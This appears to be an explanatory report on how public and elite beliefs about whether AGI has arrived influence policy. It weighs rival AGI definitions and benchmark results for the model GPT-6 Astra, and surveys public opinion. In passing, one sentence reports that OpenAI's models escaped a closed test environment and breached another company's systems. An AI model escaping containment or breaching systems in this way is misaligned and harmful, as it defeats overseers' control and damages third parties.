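# How public belief about whether AI has reached general intelligence shapes policy

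## What does it mean for belief about AGI to drive policy?

In September 2026, executives at two large American technology companies said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a broad range of mental tasks, had arrived. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He pointed to no test that Astra had passed. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". That weekend Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on the social network X that AGI had arrived, in response to news that OpenAI had trained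 Astra on Nvidia's hardware (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*).

Governments have to decide whether to act while people are making claims like these. They pass laws and set budgets based on what voters, officials and executives believe about AI, and those beliefs may be more or less accurate. We need some vocabulary to discuss how much policy depends on these beliefs and how much it depends on what AI can actually do.

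Artificial intelligence is software that does things people normally need their minds for, such as translating a letter or playing chess. Most past AI programs did one such thing, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do many. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, described AGI to a US Senate subcommittee as "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good, who imagined machines that improve their own design until they surpass people.

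People often confuse AGI with superintelligence. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes them by treating generality and skill as separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. Musser notes that AGI has existed for several years by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

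### Capability, belief and policy

Capability is what an AI system demonstrably does on stated tasks under stated conditions. Belief is what people think is true of AI. Policy is what governments do about AI, including statutes, executive orders, spending, and decisions not to act. Any of these can change without the others changing.

It matters a good deal whose belief we mean. Surveys measure public belief, what ordinary people think. Elite belief, what legislators, officials, executives and advisers think, is harder to measure because few researchers have asked about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a 2025 survey study, identified only one earlier study of what US policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a NOTUS reporter built a database of members' public statements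 and bills and found that their views now largely track party lines. The database is useful, but public statements show what members want people to hear, which may differ from what they privately think.

What politicians think voters believe can differ from both. Pilet, Varone and colleagues describe two ways for policy to match public preferences. Voters can elect representatives who already share their views, or representatives can estimate what the public wants and act on that. If the estimate is wrong, a politician can sincerely try to follow the public and still choose a policy it doesn't want.

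Politicians' picture of public opinion is often wrong. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate politicians*, asked 866 politicians in four countries to estimate the share of the public that supported various proposals, then compared more than 10,000 estimates with actual opinion. The politicians made large errors, regularly got the majority view wrong, and did hardly better than ordinary citizens. The errors can also lean in one direction. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians and found that state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. The political scientist Leah Stokes and colleagues found that senior congressional staff also misjudge constituents' opinions, and that those who rely more on conservative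 and business interest groups for information have more skewed perceptions.

These studies concern policy preferences, not beliefs about whether a technology exists, so they apply to AGI only by analogy. Still, a legislator might act on the mistaken impression that the public believes AGI has arrived. An observer who saw only the legislator's speech and vote would then wrongly conclude that public belief had influenced the vote.

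### The bank and the comet

People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions have real results even when the belief is false. Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem, after William Isaac Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas, who wrote in 1928, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." For example, if a legislature passes an emergency law because it wrongly believes AGI has arrived, the law still applies.

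In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how a false belief can lead people to act in a way that makes it true. His example is an invented bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour take their money out, the growing queue convinces others, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, because astronomers' predictions of the comet's return do not affect its orbit.

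AGI is more like the comet than the bank. The bank could stay solvent only as long as depositors trusted it, so their beliefs about its solvency helped determine whether it was solvent. A model's ability to write a working program does not depend in this way on what people believe about it. Astra could do the same things the morning after Huang's post as the morning before, however many people the post persuaded.

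The comparison with the comet gets weaker over the years, because belief attracts money. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes excitement about AGI as a source of "faith-based investment strategies" in enormous data centres. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that a shared belief, much like faith, shapes investment and policy, often without tangible progress to show for it. The part about progress now looks too strong for AI models. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips in its largest training run, and the results Fried lists include an improved mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. If investors pay for such runs because they expect AGI, their expectation helps bring it nearer, but only through the chips and engineers it pays for, and the effort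 can still fail.

Beliefs about AGI could also start a self-fulfilling arms race between two governments, even if neither has AGI. In one of Merton's examples, two nations think war is inevitable, arm against each other, and so help to cause the war. Mitre's testimony raises the same worry about AGI: nations' perceptions of whether it is feasible, and of what the first to build it would gain, "could become as critical as the technology itself". In a footnote, Merton also describes the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it fails. For example, a government that believes AGI is a year away might block the training run that would have produced it. The belief would then look foolish, though it may have been correct when the government acted on it.

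### Holding capability fixed

The sociologist Michael Biggs points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) that, on its own, the claim that beliefs have consequences is a truism. To find out whether a belief affected the outcome in a particular case, he asks what would have happened had the belief been different. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, and the pupil then does well. The teacher's expectation helped to produce that result if the same pupil would have done badly under a teacher who expected little, but if the pupil would have done well anyway, the teacher had only noticed a talent.

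The same test works for policy. Keep the capability of AI systems exactly as it was, imagine that the relevant people had believed something else, and ask whether the government would have acted differently. In symbols, let policy P depend on capability C and belief B, with everything else held constant. Belief makes a difference at capability C if

P(C, B₁) ≠ P(C, B₂)

for two beliefs B₁ and B₂ that people could realistically have held.

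But this condition is rather easy to meet, because capability can affect legislation only through somebody's belief about it. Suppose engineers demonstrate that a model can break into well-defended networks, and legislators hear of it and pass a security law. They probably would not have passed it if they had not believed the engineers, so belief made a difference, but that belief only reflected what the model could do. To show that belief moved policy independently of capability, one must also show that belief diverged from actual capability, or that it changed for some reason other than a change in the machines.

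The strong case for belief driving policy is one where belief changes while AI capability stays the same. A small example is Huang's post, which came the weekend after Astra's release on Thursday, September 3. Anyone the post persuaded had changed their mind about the same model, so if a government had then acted because of such changes in belief, better technology could not explain the action. Clear examples are rare in AI because new models appear every few weeks.

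More often belief and capability change together, and then the evidence can support only the weaker claim that policy followed belief where the two differed. For example, a bill might follow a headline about an advance made a year earlier, or two governments might respond differently to the same models because their officials view them differently. Such comparisons always leave other explanations possible. Fried reports that worry about the pace of AI had been growing since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A legislator who called for new rules that September might have been responding to the breach and not cared whether AI counted as AGI.

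Sometimes there is no agreed fact against which to judge a belief about AGI. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". If researchers cannot settle whether Astra is AGI, nobody can say that a senator who thinks so is mistaken. Biggs found a similar problem in Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires the original belief to be false. In Biggs's example, police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, but one can still ask whether it would have dispersed if the police had held off. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". For AGI, one can likewise hold fixed what the systems can do, task by task, and ask whether policy changes with the label people put on them, without deciding whether the label is correct.

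A series of exercises at RAND comes fairly close to running that comparison. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a single scenario in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that China's Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims is AGI, and asks for government support. Participants disagreed about how to respond. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual processes. Those who put more weight on safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China in exchange for an understanding with it. Recommendations also depended on how much time people thought they had, which in turn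 depended on how each of them defined AGI.

This is good evidence that beliefs about AGI can change advice when the reported facts stay the same, but weaker evidence about laws. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so people who feared China more may have differed in other ways that explain their advice. Each session was also a two-hour tabletop game, according to RAND's Rich Girven, with no voters, lobbyists or courts involved.

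### Being right, being wrong, and not believing

Suppose there is a fact about whether AGI has been reached. People could then be right or wrong in believing that it has, and right or wrong in believing that it hasn't. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) uses a similar grid for the question of whether AI systems can feel. Applied to AGI, the grid has four combinations of fact and belief, and each can lead to a mistake, including the two where belief is correct.

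| | AGI not reached | AGI reached |
|---|---|---|
| People believe it has not been reached | Officials take "no AGI" to mean "no danger" and ignore narrower systems that already do harm | Officials keep rules, safeguards and budgets designed for weaker machines |
| People believe it has been reached | Officials spend money, restrict products or hand over work on the strength of abilities that no system has | Officials treat arrival as settling everything and rush, without asking what the system can and cannot do |

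The grid identifies the kind of mistake but gives little indication of which policy will follow. A government that wrongly thinks AGI has arrived might ban it or pour money into it, and the RAND participants, faced with the same corporate announcement, leaned towards both racing China and reaching an agreement with it. The response depends largely on what else people believe, above all whether they expect AGI to be dangerous or merely useful.

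Caviola gives two cautions about the original grid that also apply here. First, using the grid requires someone to know the truth, but the best available substitute is expert opinion, and people may dispute who counts as an expert. Second, the grid treats society as having a single view. Voters, legislators and company executives could easily fall in different rows on AGI at the same time, so it matters in practice whose beliefs determine policy.

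Disbelief in AGI shapes policy just as belief does. In the Swedish survey *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), most respondents did not expect AGI ever to occur, and 12% expected it within ten years. A finance minister who agreed with the majority would have no reason to set aside money for AGI. That lack of funding would result from belief as much as a crash programme would, but it would be much harder to find. A law has a date, a text and a voting record, and historians can ask its sponsors about their reasons. A bill that nobody wrote leaves no such evidence, so a search for cases where belief drove policy will tend to miss those where sceptics chose not to act.

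Some measures depend less on whether AGI has arrived. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum that the policy research group held in the US Capitol in September 2025 on what it called "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. These are steps a government would be glad to have taken whether AGI came soon, late or never. A legislator can support them without deciding whether AGI has arrived, although one who thinks all talk of advanced AI is fantasy probably won't take part in discussing them.

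## Why do researchers disagree about whether AGI has been reached?

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman both announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which the researchers' association published a week after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Their announcements would therefore have given little help to a legislator trying to find out whether AGI had arrived in September 2026.

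In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant an AI able to create a $1 billion company, as Roytburg recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). On an earnings call in late August, he called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His post about Astra came eleven days later and did not mention a billion-dollar company.

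In an interview recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, without specifying which. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published the remark in a summary by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*.

Researchers who do define their terms disagree as well, and for better reasons.

### How the term changed

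The physicist Mark Gubrud made the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone noticed. He used the term to mean AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take a human's place in almost any industrial or military operation.

A group of researchers then invented the term again. In 2001 they were planning a book about machines with general abilities, because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters. After they rejected "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" as titles, Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on their mailing list. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about why people still won't call GPT-6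 AGI, recounts this history. Around 2005 Gubrud correctly said in an online discussion that he had used the phrase first, but by then the name had stuck. Ben Goertzel co-edited the book, workshops under the same name began in 2006, and Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

These people used AGI as the name for an ambition. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was taken for a "nutcase". A research programme doesn't need an exact definition of success, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The lack of a definition became a problem only when companies began to say that they had reached AGI.

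Meanwhile, the meaning of AGI changed in two ways. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the middle of the twentieth century, though only the ambition is about that old and the phrase came later. According to the article, AGI at first included physical jobs such as fixing a car, but most of the field adopted narrower definitions when robotics fell behind, which made AGI easier to reach. At the same time, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser, many people began to use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or conscious machines, which made it harder to reach.

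### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition excludes systems that only match people or that need constant supervision. It also makes no exception for economically valuable physical work, such as plumbing and nursing. OpenAI has since moved away from this language. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

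*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others, classifies AI systems as narrow or general and grades their skill separately. The grades are "emerging" for a system that does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, "competent" for one that at least matches the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" for one that outperforms everyone. A general system needs to reach a grade on most cognitive tasks, but not all, to earn it. *Levels of AGI* rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT "emerging AGI". Under this scheme, whether AGI has arrived depends on which grade is meant. In March 2026, Legg and other DeepMind researchers followed up by proposing to test AI systems on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, as Fortune (2026) reported.

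In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used psychological theory of human mental abilities, and adapted the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. They deliberately leave out physical skill and commercial value, noting that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

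Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set a much lower standard for AGI. In a 2023 essay they argued that it already existed, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas suggests that a machine that masters language can take on an open-ended range of other tasks, because predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. Musser points out that people are a poor guide here, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate talking from reasoning so cleanly.

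### Working through the Hendrycks score

The Hendrycks definition is the only one of the four that includes a numerical score. It covers ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 is AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
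| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

If sᵢ is the share of domain i that a system has mastered and wᵢ is the weight of that domain, the score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

with every weight set at 0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues say openly that other weights would be reasonable, and the choice matters a great deal to the total. Suppose a tester thinks that knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning are the heart of intelligence, gives those four domains 20% each, and divides the remaining 20% equally among the other six. GPT-5 then scores 79%. Suppose another tester thinks that a mind which can't remember yesterday is barely a mind, and gives half the weight to long-term memory storage. Now GPT-5 scores 32%. Because the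 model has full marks in two domains and nothing in a third, a sufficiently determined tester could get any number from 0 to 100.

The choice of weights doesn't change the verdict at the official bar of 100%, because a weighted average of ten scores reaches 100% only if all ten are perfect, as long as every weight is above zero. The weights can matter only if the bar is lower. At 75%, for example, GPT-5 would count as AGI under the weights of the tester who favours schoolwork, but not under Hendrycks's.

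There is a decent case for a lower bar than the one Hendrycks and colleagues set. Their short definition refers to a well-educated adult, but they concede that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, rather than being well educated "in the sense of having a college degree". Many graduates would score below 100%, so the scoring sets a much higher standard than the definition does.

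One could also require a minimum score in every domain. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-5 passes five of the ten domains. At 40% it passes eight, and at 30% nine. It can't pass all ten at any mark above zero because it scores zero on storing new long-term memories. A minimum seems closer to what people mean by "general" than an average does, since strength in algebra doesn't make up for forgetting every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an imaginary system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory. They say it would be functionally impaired by a form of "amnesia", and recommend that testers publish the score for each domain alongside the total.

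Their published scores stop at GPT-5, and Astra came out more than a year after it. Some of the points GPT-5 missed look much easier to get now. It scored nothing for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and Astra does extremely well on a test of a very similar ability. Memory is harder to judge. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a feature of its coding tool Codex that lets the model keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", strengths that cover for a weakness. A tester who counts the notes as memory might give Astra several of the ten points for memory, while one who tests the model without this feature would give it few or none.

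### What Astra can do

The question of what counts as part of the model also explains why Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test that people cited most. The test is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation that runs the test gave it to 458 people. People can solve all of the games.

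Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. With reasoning set to medium, the gap was wider, at 38.6% against 98.4%.

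OpenAI advertised Astra's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol got its score in the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. That is still a very large jump in one generation. There are good reasons, though, to use the higher number as a measure of what Astra can do. A person playing one of these games doesn't lose their train of thought after every move, and OpenAI says that its settings better match real-world use. The lower number is better for comparing companies' models, because they are all tested under the same conditions.

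ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has reached human efficiency if measured by the number of actions, since it needed fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But it is far less efficient in cost. Its better run cost about $19,000, while the foundation calculates in a footnote that the electricity for a human brain costs about $0.006 for a 90-minute session.

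In April the foundation had written of its human data, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." After Astra, it still declined to call the model AGI. This was consistent with its statement when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the test measures only fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently, and that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

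After checking Astra against a long list of proposed tests, the AGI Society similarly concluded that there is no generally accepted test of AGI. The older proposals include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which it has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores on newer tests range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

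The report also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The proof is therefore better evidence on whether OpenAI has AGI internally than on whether the product it released is AGI.

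Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed on a list of ten tasks and took success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Some are things that ordinary people do, such as following a new film and laughing in the right places, or learning a new video game within hours. Some are professional work: writing accurate biographies, legal briefs without invented cases and large programs without bugs, and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The rest are writing prize-winning books and Oscar-standard screenplays, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Astra's record suggests that it is close on the games and the proofs. But almost no human could do eight of the ten, so a machine could fail this test and still match nearly everyone.

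### Where the verdicts part

The table below shows how Astra fares under the four definitions. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, and only the bottom row is easy to decide.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench; no evidence on physical work | Not shown, and probably not |
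| *Levels of AGI* | Breadth, plus a grade for performance | Chatbots were already "emerging" in 2023; Astra beats the median tester at unfamiliar games | Yes at the lowest grade; "competent" is arguable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in all ten domains | Very strong in mathematics and reasoning; long-term memory depends on stored notes | Almost certainly not |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks without specific training | Does this, as did the models of 2023 | Yes, but so were its predecessors |

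The first row is less certain than it should be because OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, when the news site EconoTimes covered the matter in October 2026. The percentages in the table don't settle the matter either, since a score of 41.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. The evidence on autonomy is clearer. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%, which is still well below what most employers would want.

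Hardly any of these definitions supports the claim that AGI arrived in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put the date years earlier, while under the charter's definition and the Hendrycks score, AGI is probably still in the future. Only the "competent" grade leaves room for Astra to have been the model that reached AGI, and anyone who calls Astra AGI should probably say the same of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's own launch table shows Fable ahead of Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and also ahead on a general index of AI ability.

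The consultancy Forrester dates AGI to Astra, using a definition it wrote in August 2025. The criteria in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* are whether a system can build tools, teach itself and collaborate. Astra easily meets the first, having written its own software in the middle of a game. But what it learns lasts only a single session, and Forrester calls its collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester still counts Astra as AGI because the lowest of its four stages requires only that a system work within one domain under close supervision, which is a strange standard for general intelligence.

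### Researchers who look at the same machines

In February 2026, before Astra existed, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Much of their argument consists of removing requirements for general intelligence. No person is perfect or knows every field, so they argue that a machine doesn't have to either, and that it needn't think the way people do. This is a good reply to the Marcus–Brundage list, but a weaker one to anyone who points to something that nearly all people can do and the machines can't, most obviously remembering what happened last week.

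Marcus answered Huang's post within hours. According to Forrester, he said that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Yet in a first reaction, quoted by the Physics Forums user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus found Astra "pretty impressive". He also felt vindicated because the model used explicit symbols to represent how a game works, an approach he had recommended for years. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, since he helped to write the Hendrycks definition and then relied on his ten tasks instead. This seems unfair, because he and Brundage had agreed on those tasks before the Hendrycks paper appeared, and Astra very probably meets neither standard.

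Goertzel has been using Astra, and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is odd, because if AGI means matching humans, a machine that can do whatever Goertzel can do is most of the way to AGI. The creative spark is a real requirement, but it is hard to test. For example, OpenAI's launch results include a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240, and one could call this creative or very fast search without changing the proof.

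Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the machines got their abilities. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better. This standard is stricter than ARC Prize's definition, which requires only human-level efficiency. Chen and his co-authors would presumably reply that learning still counts when it is inefficient.

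### Facts, definitions and values

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether people are arguing about words by banning the disputed word and seeing what they still disagree about. Without the word "AGI", it is hard to find anything that Bach and Agüera y Arcas still disagree about. Both know that language models train on a vast amount of text and can then attempt almost any question, but they differ over whether such a system should be called AGI.

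Other disagreements are about facts. One is whether an AI can build a billion-dollar company by itself, as Huang's old definition requires. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that until somebody sees one "it's a hypothetical". The signs so far are poor. 虎嗅网 reports that an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Researchers also disagree about whether Astra's skill at small games carries over to messier problems, and whether it does most paid work better than people. They could answer these questions with better tests, and a company with the right data could answer some of them quite quickly.

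The values are harder to see because people rarely state them. Someone who chooses the charter's definition has decided that work matters most about AI. Someone who chooses the Hendrycks definition cares more about whether machines have minds like ours, and someone who follows Bach admires elegance in a mind. A person who worries mainly about danger may not need any of these definitions. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which the company sees a need for stronger safeguards, and that rating doesn't depend on whether the model can remember a conversation or make coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise give separate names to AI that can wage cyberwar, AI that can create a pandemic, and AI that can do AI research without human help, and they write that any of these could come before or after AGI.

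People also disagree about whether it is worse to apply the AGI label too early or too late. Forrester wants businesses to adopt the label now because it will make them plan. Marcus thinks a premature label lets companies with something to sell decide a scientific question. They could both be right about Astra and still disagree about this.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Researchers may never settle whether AGI has been reached, because AGI may be what the philosopher Walter Bryce Gallie called in 1956 an "essentially contested concept", like art, democracy or social justice. Gallie thought people could reasonably argue over the proper use of such concepts forever, because no evidence or reasoning could settle the question. He set out seven conditions for such a concept. It must describe an achievement that people value. The achievement must have several parts, and people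 must be able to rank those parts differently. The concept must be open to revision as circumstances change. Each side must know that others reject its use of the word, and defend its own use against theirs. All sides must look back to a shared original example. Finally, it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves on that original achievement.

AGI clearly meets the middle conditions. It has many parts, and the Hendrycks weights show how differently people can rank them. The move away from physical tasks shows how the concept changes. Marcus and Forrester both know that they are using the word against each other. It is less clear whether AGI is something people value. Huang used the word as praise, but others use it as a warning, in a way that people don't use "democracy."

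AGI fits the condition of a shared example least well. Supporters of rival ideas of democracy can all claim to be heirs of the same historical democratic movements, but there is no early AGI that everyone admires. The best candidate is the human mind, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the only existing example of general intelligence and ARC Prize calls "our only proof point". But the human mind is an example of intelligence, not of AGI, and Goertzel doesn't regard the human level as special. Whether AGI meets the last condition is doubtful too. Arguments over AGI have produced better tests, as when ARC Prize responds to each beaten benchmark by planning a harder one, but it is doubtful that they have improved anyone's understanding of the human mind.

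People who disagree about whether AGI has been reached are counting different things, so the term is not merely vague in the way "bald" is. No particular hair marks the boundary of baldness, but everyone agrees about what to count. Brockman treats AGI as vague in this way when he says that the threshold falls at the last model, this one or the next. If vagueness were the only difficulty, people would disagree only about a few borderline models, and the disagreement would fade as models improved. Instead, they disagree about models released more than three years apart.

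The term "AGI" is vague, but much of the disagreement arises because it is also ambiguous, with one name covering several different ideas. Ambiguity is easier to resolve than essential contestedness, because people can specify a meaning, such as "better than humans at most paid work" or "full marks in ten domains", and then check whether AI meets it. The dispute continues after that because the name carries prestige. Gallie's description of essentially contested concepts fits this part of the dispute quite well, even if AGI fails his full test.

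Researchers have different thresholds in mind, so their disagreement doesn't prove that AGI has not arrived. 虎嗅网 argues that it does, because nobody would still be arguing if a machine had really crossed the threshold. But a much better machine could satisfy both the charter and the Hendrycks score, and Bach could still object that it was trained on too much text.

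## What does the public believe about AGI, and does it change what people want from government?

Members of the public usually hear the term AGI without any of the definitions that researchers argue over, and some pollsters leave it undefined on purpose. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. They asked people to guess how many years it would take for somebody to create "the first artificial general intelligence", and did not define the term because they did not want to impose a meaning on it. The median guess was two years, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024).

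That would put AGI in the middle of 2025, meaning that at least half of the people who named a number in 2023 expected it within two years. Yet in Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade, then about five years away. Americans could have become far more sceptical in between, but this seems unlikely because chatbots improved a great deal over those two years. More probably, at least one of the surveys measured something other than a settled belief about AGI.

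The 2023 survey was a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the research organisation Sentience Institute has run since 2021. Only the supplement included the AGI question, so the two-year figure comes from a single survey and can't show a trend. In the next wave, in November and December 2024, the institute asked whether any existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Believing that an AI is sentient is different from believing that AGI exists, because a machine could in principle be very intelligent and feel nothing.

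### Does AI already match people?

Between January 2021 and December 2025, YouGov polled Americans eleven times on which of several statements about robots they agreed with most, with 1,001 to 1,085 respondents each time. One statement, as worded in Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026), was "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans". The other options were that robots would be able to do this in the future, that they never would, "none of these" and "don't know".

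The word "most" in the statement probably makes the tracker understate how many people think the best AI has overtaken humans. Someone who thinks the best chatbot is cleverer than any professor should still reject the statement if they think most robots are simple machines like robot vacuum cleaners. Our World in Data's chart title leaves out "most", so the answers appear to be about robots in general.

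YouGov polled 1,110 American adult citizens on July 16–20, 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI launched Astra. Its question was better: it asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, other kinds of people, and named public figures. It also asked how AI compares with humans at three types of reasoning.

| AI compared with | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
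| The average person | 33% | 29% |
| The average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% |
| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% |
| Barack Obama | 37% | 27% |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist | 23% | 27% |
| Humans, on questions needing factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Humans, on questions needing complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Humans, on questions needing creativity | 25% | 37% |

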